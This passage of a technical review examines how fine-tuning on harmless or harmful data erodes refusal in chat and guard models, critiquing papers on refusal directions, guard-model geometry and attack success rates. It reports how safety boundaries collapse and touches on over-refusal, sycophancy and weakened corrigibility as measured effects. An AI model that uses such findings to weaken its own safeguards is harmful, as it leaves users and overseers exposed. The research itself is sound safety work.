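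Combining the warm-up with 1,000 safety examples produced the lowest attack rates among the models tuned on this mix of reasoning problems and conversations: 12.9% for Llama-2, 9.2% for Llama-3 and 17.6% for Qwen2. The safety examples alone lowered Llama-2's rate from 61.2% to 35.3%. Du and colleagues did not test them alone on the other two models, so the combined results for those models are weak evidence about the direction.

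### A cone instead of a single direction

A single direction may be too simple a description of refusal, since earlier work found cones of several dimensions in which every direction controls it. Asif and Amiri (2026) used such a cone in *RefusalGuard* to distinguish three changes that a single cosine similarity would not separate. The activations of harmful requests can leave the refusal region, the region itself can rotate, or the activations can concentrate in a small part of the region, which would make refusal brittle.

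They described the region by k perpendicular directions, collected in a matrix B₀. The cone consists of all combinations of these directions with non-negative coefficients. To detect activations leaving the region, they computed the cosine between each activation and its projection onto the k directions. To detect the region turning, they extracted a new set of directions Bₜ after training and computed

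drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

where ‖·‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The result is 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the old region and the new one. For brittleness they measured how evenly an activation was spread over the k directions.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found all three changes. The table follows training without any protection.

| Training step | Alignment with old region | Drift of the region | Attack success |
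|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

A drift of 0.31 corresponds to a turn of about 46 degrees if all the directions turned equally. Drift was largest at layer 16 of the five layers measured and smaller at layer 24, so it did not increase steadily with depth as Du and colleagues saw in Llama models. Asif and Amiri also estimated the share of each training update's length that fell inside the refusal region. That share rose from 0.12 to 0.46. A random update would have a share of about 0.03, given four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

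The evidence for brittleness is less reliable. The largest of the four coordinates held 31% of the total before training and 53% afterwards, while the entropy, a measure of evenness, fell from 1.384 to 1.252. Both changes indicate a less even distribution, but the two figures after training are inconsistent. If the largest of four shares averages 53%, the entropy as the paper defines it cannot average more than about 1.21, which is below the reported 1.252.

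All the measures worsened together, so the trajectory alone cannot show which change caused the damage. Asif and Amiri therefore penalized the part of each update that lies inside the refusal region. As they raised the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.5, drift fell from 0.31 to 0.05 and attack success from 41% to 7%, with intermediate strengths giving intermediate values. Task performance fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. This dose-response relation is cleaner than ProCon's, but it also lacks a control with a random region. The penalty also suppresses all three changes at once.

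Asif and Amiri report geometric measurements only for training on ten deliberately harmful examples, which limits what the experiment shows about ordinary updates. For harmless data, they report only the models' behaviour. After LoRA training on maths problems, medical questions or general instructions, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 33% to 40%, compared with 3.5% to 5.5% with RefusalGuard.

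The other feature is that RefusalGuard builds on representation fine-tuning, which keeps all the model's weights fixed and learns small edits to the activations. The harmless-data comparison changes the training method as well as adding the penalty, so part of the benefit may come from the fixed weights.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

An update can disturb other behaviours besides refusal. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues measured 15 behaviours, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery of the user, stereotyping, acceptance of correction and a stated preference for power. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or programming and compared three methods.

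Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a reference solution. KL-regularised tuning adds a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from those of the original. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Elcock and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem and a weak KL penalty.

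Supervised tuning moved the 15 measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and RLVR by 1.53. In a statistical test with a 5-point margin, 18 of the 60 model-measure pairs had shifted after supervised tuning, but only 3 after RLVR. All three RLVR shifts were in Llama-3.1-8B, which afterwards resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

After supervised tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations had improved and 30 had worsened, with changes from −26 to +18 points. The KL penalty reduced both kinds of change. In a sweep on two of the models, the average shift fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 4.26 at β = 0.05 and 2.29 at β = 0.5. Using the penalty to preserve a model's good behavior therefore also preserves more of its bad behavior.

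The comparison with RLVR rests on one run for each model, method and task, and it is confounded because the supervised runs used a learning rate two to four times as high and about twice as many training steps. Smaller updates may explain part of RLVR's advantage. Another possible explanation is that RLVR trains on text the model already tends to write, while a reference solution may pull it towards an unfamiliar style. The weak KL penalty is a less likely explanation because a coefficient ten times as large had little effect in supervised tuning, although the two objectives are not on the same scale.

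The earlier *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found that RLVR on maths and programming preserved refusals, and offered a theoretical reason. In their model, ideal RLVR multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by exp(g/β), where g is that kind's chance of earning the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the share of safe answers does not change. If they aren't, the change is at most the covariance between safety and this multiplier, divided by the multiplier's average.

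The argument treats each prompt separately, but in a real network all prompts share the same weights. The theorem cannot guarantee that refusals survive, so the measurements are better evidence.

### How closely internal drift tracked behaviour

Elcock and colleagues also examined how the models represent seven concepts internally. For each concept, they collected contrasting examples, such as flattering and non-flattering replies, and chose the layer at which the two groups were easiest to separate. They then divided the distance between the group averages after training by the distance before. A ratio below 1 means the groups moved closer together.

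Supervised tuning shrank several of these distances, including the one for refusal, and RLVR mostly preserved them. When Elcock and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths with the KL penalty, the refusal ratio was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and recovered to 0.92 at higher values of β.

Across trained checkpoints, the change in internal distance correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts. The correlation was positive for refusal (0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92), self-awareness (0.81), stereotyping (0.69), corrigibility, or accepting correction or shutdown (0.65), and coordination with other AI systems (0.57). It was negative for power-seeking (−0.95) and sycophancy, the flattery measure (−0.78). Squaring the refusal correlation suggests that the change in distance accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the change in refusal behaviour.

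That is a strong relation for a measurement that takes so little compute, but it may overstate how well the distance would work as a monitor. The width of the intervals implies about 20 checkpoints per concept, which are not independent because they share four starting models. The pooled data also mix methods. If supervised tuning changes both quantities a lot and RLVR changes neither, the two will correlate even if internal distance does not distinguish damaging supervised runs from harmless ones. Because the sign differs between concepts, an operator would also need behavioural tests to learn whether compression is good or bad.

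Elcock and colleagues also report that some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse during supervised training and then partly recovered. The activations kept moving further from the original model's even as these behaviours recovered.

### When a direction turns without doing harm

The angle between two directions says nothing about the layers that use them. Suppose a later layer decides whether to refuse by computing v · x, where x is the activation and v is a set of weights. If an update rotates every activation by a matrix Q and rotates v in the same way, the result is

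(Qv) · (Qx) = v · x

The model behaves exactly as before, even if the refusal direction has turned by 90 degrees.

Refusal can work in different coordinates in different models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a refusal vector mapped between two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 had the same effect as one extracted in the receiving model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a stricter, rotation-only map to transfer refusal directions between architectures. Removing the transferred direction raised attack success in every non-transformer model tested, while a random direction sent through the same map had much less effect.

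Large rotations also occur within one model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers refitted probes during fine-tuning, and the probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees while harmful and benign answers stayed separable. A frozen probe stopped working in that experiment because the harmful activations shifted across its fixed boundary, which is an offset rather than a rotation.

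Ruellan and Benavides-Prado test most directly whether a turn in the refusal direction means harm. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in three orders. Some runs used only these tasks. Others added 500 stored examples, 350 of which were harmful requests. In these runs, they trained the model either to give the supplied refusals and helpful answers or to match the original model's output scores on the examples. The last column of the table shows what share of refusals disappeared when they erased the refusal direction newly extracted from each model.

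| Model | Training | Cosine with original direction | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Refusals removed by erasing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 1.00 | 52.1% | 13.0% | 42% |
| | Tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | 3.9% | −29% |
| | With supplied answers | 0.72 | 1.0% | 66.4% | 19% |
| | Matching original outputs | 0.98 | 46.7% | 18.1% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1.00 | 5.8% | 72.4% | 69% |
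| | Tasks only | 0.89 | 38.3% | 11.1% | 65% |
| | With supplied answers | 0.83 | 1.2% | 77.2% | 6% |
| | Matching original outputs | 0.99 | 4.9% | 74.9% | 71% |

Mistral's direction turned by about 43 degrees in an update that left it with an attack success rate of 69.6%, and by 44 degrees in one that left it with a rate of 1.0%. An alarm based on the cosine would have treated these updates alike, although the first made the model more dangerous and the second made it refuse most of the harmless requests in a deliberately difficult set. A cosine near 1 was more informative, because the models whose outputs stayed close to the original's also kept their direction. But it indicated only that little had changed, and Mistral with little change still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Combining both kinds of training on the stored examples gave Mistral a cosine of 0.96 and an attack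 success rate of 7.1%, so behaviour can also change a great deal while the direction hardly turns.

This rules out the simple view that turning is harmful in itself, but it does not refute Du and colleagues, who studied updates without deliberate refusal training and proposed drift as one cause among several.

The other experiments differ in how well they exclude a harmless joint rotation. Du and colleagues' cosines do not exclude it, and their constraint does so only indirectly. Preventing an entirely harmless drift should not have helped, but the penalty also prevented other movements. RefusalGuard provides stronger evidence because the later layers' weights stay fixed, so they cannot turn with the activations as they could in an ordinary update. Edits at later layers could still compensate, however. Rotation does not change the distances that Elcock and colleagues measured, so it cannot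 explain the compression they found. That compression could still be harmless if all activations shrank in proportion.

Erasing a model's own refusal direction tests whether the model still uses it to refuse. In Llama-3 trained on the tasks alone, erasure removed 65% of refusals, close to the 69% removed in the original model. The direction had turned but still worked, so the model's much greater compliance probably had another cause. After training with supplied refusals, erasure removed only 6%, which suggests that refusal now depended on another direction or another layer. Mistral's negative figure means little, because the model refused only 15% of the 60 test prompts to begin with and the change amounts to two or three answers.

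But a direction that has rotated by 27 degrees still overlaps heavily with the old one, so erasing the new direction also removes most of the old one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test erasing the original direction in the updated model. If that removed clearly fewer refusals than erasing the new one, the later layers would have shifted to the new direction too, and the angle alone would not be a concern. If it removed as many or more, the later layers would still be relying on the old direction even though the activations had moved away from it.

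## Guard models fine-tuned on harmless data

Many services supplement a chat model's own refusals with a guard model, a separate language model that classifies each request as harmful or harmless before the chat model receives it. This is the guard's only job, so an update that damages its safety boundary defeats its purpose. Developers may still want to fine-tune a guard, for instance to adapt it to the language of a hospital or a law firm.

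Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on harmless data: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, and WildGuard, which builds on Mistral-7B. They report that Granite Guardian lost its safety boundary completely, and they recommend geometric measures as an early warning. But their WildGuard results contradict the idea that geometry predicts behaviour. The Granite result looks more like a broken model or a failed measurement than a moved boundary.

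Each guard was trained on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca for three passes, or about 188 weight updates, using LoRA at rank 8 on a model stored in 4 bits. Alpaca is an odd stand-in for specialisation because its examples aren't labelled safe or unsafe. A hospital that wanted a better guard would train it on clinical messages with those labels. Training on Alpaca instead pushes the guard towards answering requests like a chatbot.

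### Four measures of the geometry

Hossain and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, before and after training. To define a **safety subspace** at each layer, they stacked three blocks of rows into one matrix: the harmful activations minus their average, the harmless activations minus theirs, and 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 5. They then used singular value decomposition to find the 32 directions that account for most of this matrix.

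Only one of these directions, the amplified difference between the harmful and harmless averages, fits the paper's description of them as the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. The other 31 or so come from variation within each class, such as differences in topic or length, and may have little to do with the boundary.

The **drift ratio** is the share of the activations' movement that lies inside this subspace. With U for the matrix of directions, h for an activation and averages over all prompts,

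drift ratio = average ‖U(h_after − h_before)‖ / average ‖h_after − h_before‖

The numerator alone is the safety drift. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, movement in a random direction would give a ratio of about √(32/4,096) = 0.09.

The **Fisher separation score** divides the distance between the two class centres by the sum of the average spreads within the classes:

FS = ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖ / (σ_harmful + σ_harmless)

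It compares distance with spread, as the Alignment Quality Index does, so offsets and rotations leave it unchanged too.

**CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares the arrangement of the prompts before and after training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. In its linear form, it starts from a table K of the dot products between every pair of activations, after subtracting the overall average. CKA is the cosine between the old table and the new one:

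CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ K′ᵢⱼ²)

A CKA value of 1 means the arrangement is the same apart from a shift, rotation or uniform change of scale. CKA doesn't use class labels, so it can fall because a model has rearranged its topics, even if harmful and harmless prompts stay as far apart as before.

### Three guards, three patterns

Hossain and colleagues tested each guard's behaviour on 20 harmful prompts. They used keywords to sort the outputs into refusals, harmful answers and "ambiguous" outputs, which matched neither set of keywords. The geometric figures come from the last layer they examined.

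| Before → after training | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Harmful answers | 0% → 0% | 5% → 10% | 0% → 5% |
| Ambiguous outputs | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between centres | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
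| Safety drift | 48.64 | 45.99 | 17.21 |
| Drift ratio | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety behaviour better than how far the activations move. In two of the three guards, however, the Fisher score and the refusal rate moved in opposite directions. LlamaGuard's classes became less separated while its counted refusals rose, and WildGuard's classes became slightly more separated while it lost most of its refusals. CKA was 0.83 for both guards.

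WildGuard's classes were as easy to tell apart after fine-tuning as before. The distance between the class centres fell by 28%, which they take as a sign that the boundary had eroded, but the spread within the classes must also have shrunk, by about 31%, to produce the reported Fisher scores.

Elsewhere in the paper, they explain WildGuard differently, saying that training disrupted the "decision function above the subspace" but left the subspace intact. The subspace would then have lost its link to the model's output, similar to what Guo and colleagues report in chat models. This explanation is reasonable but fits poorly with where they measured. They place the measured layer at 100% of the model's depth, so the only parts above it are a normalisation step and the output weights, and their LoRA additions changed neither.

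An offset or a rotation would explain the result better. Fixed output weights act like a frozen probe because they use the same directions before and after the update. WildGuard's updated activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the originals. A shift that large could change the output completely without affecting the Fisher score, so the boundary may have moved in a way the score cannot detect.

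### What the keyword test measured

A guard normally outputs a label rather than a refusal. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a message is harmful. LlamaGuard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and *WildGuard* (2024) specifies labelled fields such as "Harmful response". Hossain and colleagues do not publish their keywords or state whether they used the guards' own prompt templates.

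LlamaGuard's results suggest that the keyword test failed to recognize its verdicts. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card, the guard catches 94.3% of harmful English prompts and flags 5.7% of harmless ones. Yet for the same model before any tuning, the keyword test measured a refusal rate of 5% and classed 90% of outputs as ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues still used LlamaGuard-3-8B as the judge in another of their experiments, which makes sense only if its verdicts are usable.

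With only 20 prompts, each output changes the refusal rate by five percentage points. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one and LlamaGuard from one to three, so a slightly different list of keywords could change either result. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the tuned guard would have let through. The behavioural test also included no harmless prompts, so it gives no false positive rate.

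The other experiment, on WildGuard alone, used four public sets of harmful requests. Attack success rose from 9.2% before tuning to 17.1% after, which is consistent with 36 and 67 successes out of 392 prompts. This is much firmer evidence that WildGuard's behaviour changed. However, the judge apparently scored WildGuard's own text. If so, the tuned model wrote harmful text more often, which is a different failure from classifying a harmful request as safe.

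Padhi and colleagues compute a continuous score by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as Granite Guardian's first word. This lets them calculate an AUC, which was 0.782 across their benchmarks for the 2B version. Repeating the measurement after the Alpaca training would have directly tested whether the guard still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, even if its most likely first word was no longer "Yes" or "No".

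### Readings of exactly zero

Granite Guardian's Fisher score of 0.00 is lower than the roughly 0.14 expected from this prompt set if the two classes had merged completely. Even if harmful and harmless activations came from the same distribution, the averages of two small samples would differ a little by chance. Repeated prompts make this difference larger, since the 40 harmful slots hold 38 different prompts and the 40 harmless slots hold only 20 different factual questions.

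The CKA of 0.00 is also suspicious. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) explain in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when the number of values per sample far exceeds the number of samples. Hossain and colleagues used 64 prompts. For activations with 4,096 entries, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite gives about 0.98 for pure noise, so scrambled activations should have produced a high CKA instead of zero.

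All the zeros would make sense if the tuned model produced the same activation for every prompt. The class centres would then coincide, and CKA would be 0 divided by 0, which a program may report as 0. If that activation were all zeros, perhaps after a numerical error, its cosine similarity to the original activations would also be 0.00, as the paper reports. The drift ratio could still be 0.77, because it would depend only on the original activations.

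The outputs are also consistent with a general breakdown of the model. Hossain and colleagues describe them as off-topic and incoherent, which is not what a model should produce after learning to answer Alpaca's instructions. They don't report whether the tuned guard could still answer an ordinary instruction. If it couldn't, the update destroyed the model's general abilities along with its safety boundary. In chat models, benign fine-tuning can have a much narrower effect. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable while compliance with harmful requests rose.

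The version that Hossain and colleagues published in June 2026 adds to the doubt about the measurements, because its plot and table disagree. For Granite Guardian, the plot gives the distance between the centres of the activations as 20.39 before training, 0.04 after it and 2.80 with the proposed protection, while the table gives 12.19, 0.00 and 11.36. The plot may show a two-dimensional projection, which would explain different units. Different units alone would not explain why the protected model recovers 93% of the original distance in the table but only 14% in the plot.

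An operator could detect a failure this complete without a geometric monitor. Granite Guardian's verdict should begin with "Yes" or "No", so counting the verdicts that begin with neither would reveal incoherent output. Whether harmful requests got through in the meantime would depend on whether the service blocks or allows requests whose verdicts it cannot read.

The CKA values for the other two guards are hard to interpret for the same statistical reason. Real activations are more structured than noise, so the CKA for unrelated arrangements may be well below 0.98, but nobody can judge 0.83 without knowing that value. Murphy and colleagues recommend comparing the measured CKA with that of shuffled data and using a corrected formula. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a model's representations raised the standard CKA, while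 the corrected version did not have this problem.

### Are concentrated safety features brittle?

Hossain and colleagues propose the specialisation hypothesis to explain why the guards differ. A guard trained only to classify harm may encode the distinction between harmful and harmless content in a few highly informative directions. This makes classification efficient, but an update that disturbs those directions would remove the whole distinction at once. A model that spreads the same information over many directions would lose it more gradually.

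The idea is plausible, but testing it requires a measure of concentration taken before the update, such as the number of directions a probe needs to reach its full accuracy. Hossain and colleagues report no such measure. They use Granite Guardian's drift ratio of 0.77 to infer that its features were concentrated, but that ratio describes the update's effect and so cannot independently predict it. A high ratio is also weak evidence of concentration, because most of the 32 directions in the subspace describe variation within the classes.

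The three guards fall in the same order by drift ratio as by loss of refusals, but two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six. Granite Guardian is the smallest of the three and comes from a different model family, so its size or architecture could explain the difference equally well. If its zeros come from a numerical failure, only two usable cases remain.

Their comparison with general-purpose models is weak too. They contrast Granite Guardian's fall of 85 points with drops of about 55 points in chat models, citing the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. In those experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca with standard settings had an effect less than half as large as the cited drop, and it was measured on a different scale from keyword refusals. A fairer control would be Granite Guardian's parent, a general Granite 3.0 chat model that Padhi and colleagues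 fine-tuned to build the guard. Training both on the same Alpaca examples would test whether specialisation makes a model more fragile, while keeping size and architecture constant.

### The proposed protection and the early-warning claim

To limit the damage, Hossain and colleagues propose Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, which penalises movement inside the safety subspace. The penalty gives more weight to directions in which activations are large and becomes stronger when it and the new task pull the weights in opposite directions. In about 188 updates, however, the formula can move the penalty's strength only from 0.1 to somewhere between 0.08 and 0.125. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts, with a Fisher score of 0.55 and a CKA of 0.98. WildGuard refused 20%, still below its original 35%, but its attack success rate fell to 3.6%. The penalty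 evidently prevented whatever broke Granite Guardian, but the recovered geometry is less impressive than it looks because the method trains on the same kind of safety prompts used to measure it. In WildGuard, the penalty barely reduced the drift it targets, from 17.21 to 17.17, so its benefit there needs another explanation. The paper reports neither the promised experiments isolating each component nor a score for performance on the new task.

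Hossain and colleagues write that geometric measures reveal a collapse before the outputs do, but they report both only before and after training, the same gap as in the ShareGPT test of the Alignment Quality Index. In WildGuard, refusals had already fallen by the measurement after training, and the Fisher score still gave no warning. Saving a checkpoint every 20 updates would have provided nine points in time, enough to compare how the Fisher score and the guard's verdicts changed during training.

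## One hundred harmless examples that disable refusal

WildGuard refused less often after fine-tuning, even though its two classes had become slightly easier to tell apart. Guo and colleagues argue in the most detail that harmless training data can break the link between a chat model's internal boundary and its answers. In their account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training only connects that representation to refusals. Fine-tuning then breaks the connection but leaves the representation largely intact.

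The experiments show convincingly that refusals collapse, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker because several of the tests would give similar results under other explanations. The best evidence that a model still recognises harm comes from other groups, who mostly worked with models trained on harmful data.

### Collapse in 25 weight updates

Guo and colleagues tested the released versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with two versions of each that had extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. They fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 Alpaca examples, in five passes with batches of 20, for a total of 25 weight updates. GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers to HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. The middle columns of the table give attack success rates.

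| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples | MMLU before → after (all weights, 100 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
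| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

The collapse depends on neither the Alpaca data nor the method of safety training. A hundred examples from Dolly raised attack success in the four safety-trained models from 0% to between 64.5% and 79.6%. In a Llama model that had learned to refuse through direct preference optimisation, attack success rose from 0% to 67.0%.

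The effect depends on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, 100 examples did far less damage, and attack success fell in both released models. This protection weakened with 5,000 examples.

Updating all the weights also reduced the models' general ability. Llama lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU after only 25 updates, and after training on 5,000 examples it scored 28% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Llama's lost refusals were therefore part of a wider loss of ability. Qwen's results are better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because it lost only 3 to 5 points on MMLU while attack success rose by 56 to 72 points.

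### Sharpness in the last layer

To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher sharpness, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights affects the model's answers. For each harmful prompt i, let gᵢ be the list of slopes that relate the log-probability of a refusal to each weight. The Fisher matrix averages the products of these slopes over N prompts:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The sharpness λ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Moving the weights a small distance α in the most sensitive direction changes the model's output probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½λα².

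They estimated the sharpness λ separately for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts. They repeated the measurement with 100 science questions, in a model trained to answer them. Extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. It rose most, by a factor of 11.2, in the last layer's output projection, the matrix through which the layer's feed-forward part adds its result to the activation. For science questions, the sharpness of the same matrix rose by a factor of only 1.2. After an 11.2-fold rise, a weight change about 3.3 times smaller has the same effect on refusals.

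Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts refusal near the output. But they measured the rise in sharpness after the refusals had disappeared, so the loss of refusals could have caused it. Their slopes describe the probability of a fixed refusal text and are small when the model is almost certain to refuse. Suppose a model chooses between one refusing word and one complying word, and refuses with probability p. The squared slope of log p with respect to the difference between the two words' scores is (1 − p)². This equals 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so sharpness measured this way would rise 2,500-fold simply because the model refuses less often.

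The same effect could explain why safety training made the model look so flat. It could also explain the small rise for science questions, which the fine-tuned Llama still answered correctly 77% of the time. It doesn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the rise is somewhat informative. Measuring λ after every few updates would show whether it rises before the refusals disappear.

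### A refusal signal that loses to compliance

The next test used a logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into scores for possible next words. Normally only the last layer's activation passes through the final normalisation and the output weights. The logit lens applies these steps to earlier layers' activations too, which roughly indicates the model's eventual answer.

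Guo and colleagues applied it at the position just before the model's first word. At each layer, they computed a margin by taking the highest score among a set of refusing words and subtracting the highest score among a set of complying words. A positive margin means that a refusing word scored higher than every complying word.

In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal score climbed through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still climbed, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. The model therefore still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

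This is useful evidence about refusal, but it doesn't establish that the model still recognises harm, because the published averages cover only harmful prompts. If the refusal score rose just as much for a harmless prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe, the rise would reflect a general tendency to open responses with certain words, and a monitor could not use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

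### Swapping activations between models

Activation patching tests cause and effect more directly. Guo and colleagues ran the same harmful prompt through the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned successor. At one layer, they replaced the successor's activation at the first-word position with the one from the safety-trained model and let the remaining layers continue. They scored the result as

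effect = (margin with patch − margin without patch) / (safety-trained margin − margin without patch)

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference for refusing. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. The opposite patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one, turned the margin negative.

The figure of 96.9% does not show that the last layer is responsible, because a patch there would give a value close to 100% wherever the damage lay. Only the final normalisation and the output weights come after that layer, so the patch practically copies the safety-trained model's answer into the other model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a last-layer patch as the ceiling for judging patches at other layers.

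Patches at earlier layers are more informative, but Guo and colleagues changed the activation at only one token. Later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations from the rest of the prompt, which would weaken an early patch even if the damage was in the layers before it. Lee and colleagues replaced the activations at every token, including those the model generated, in models that had lost their refusals through LoRA training on harmful examples. Refusal recovered sharply at a particular depth, about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. The layers above that depth had also changed during training, yet they could still turn undamaged activations into a refusal. Damage near the output therefore cannot fully explain the loss of refusals, at least in those models. Repeating the procedure on models trained on Alpaca would show whether harmless data causes damage in a different place.

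### Ten safety examples or two words

After training on 100 Alpaca examples had weakened refusals, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success down to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. They also tried starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which leaves the weights unchanged. This cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

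They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase adds none. But a model can continue an apology with a refusal without recognising harm, because refusals usually follow "I'm sorry" in its training data. The argument lacks a comparison with the same phrase placed before answers to harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe. If the model apologised but gave the recipe, the phrase would have reactivated a real distinction between harmful and harmless requests. If it refused, its refusals of harmful requests would be weak evidence that it still recognises harm.

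The recovery with ten examples has the same gap. Scores on exam benchmarks stayed broadly stable after recovery training, except for drops of 11 and 13 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in the fully fine-tuned models with 10,000 safety examples. But these benchmarks don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report an even faster recovery in *Safety at One Shot*, where a single safety example restored safety in five models, regardless of how many harmful examples had damaged it. They attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that the weight changes needed for refusal lie along a few directions. That could make refusal quick to relearn whether or not a representation of harm had survived, so fast recovery is only indirect evidence for the routing account.

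In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), web-browsing agents fine-tuned for their tasks failed to refuse harmful ones, but a linear probe of their activations still gave the harmful instructions a positive average score. Adding a prefix restored refusals and pushed the final token's activation further in the probe's direction. The researchers had to train the probe on chat data, which they warn may make it less accurate for web tasks. A positive average also doesn't show how well the probe would separate harmful tasks from ordinary ones.

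### Other explanations for the collapse

A common explanation is that the collapse comes from particular harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of openly harmful ones, so training on them pushes the weights in a dangerous direction. If this is right, leaving those examples out should prevent the collapse.

Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by two published methods and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. Under the first method, attack success was 52.7% to 54.6% across the three versions of the model, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Under the second, it was 61.8% to 70.6%, and in one version the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse in most cases but isn't necessary for it. The test is limited because even the lowest-ranked examples may conflict with safety to some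 degree.

The choice of examples may also matter more when the updates are gentler. Springer and colleagues compared 100 random Alpaca examples with 100 chosen because their gradients match those of harmful data. With full fine-tuning, the random set raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 1.76 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the chosen set raised it to 3.70. The harsh updates in the other experiment may have disabled refusal regardless of which examples were used.

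In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose that the weights move gradually. They trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and took the resulting change in weights as a danger direction. They derived a safety direction from a second copy, trained to prefer safe answers. Moving the weights along the danger direction made the model steadily less safe, which confirmed that the direction represented danger as intended.

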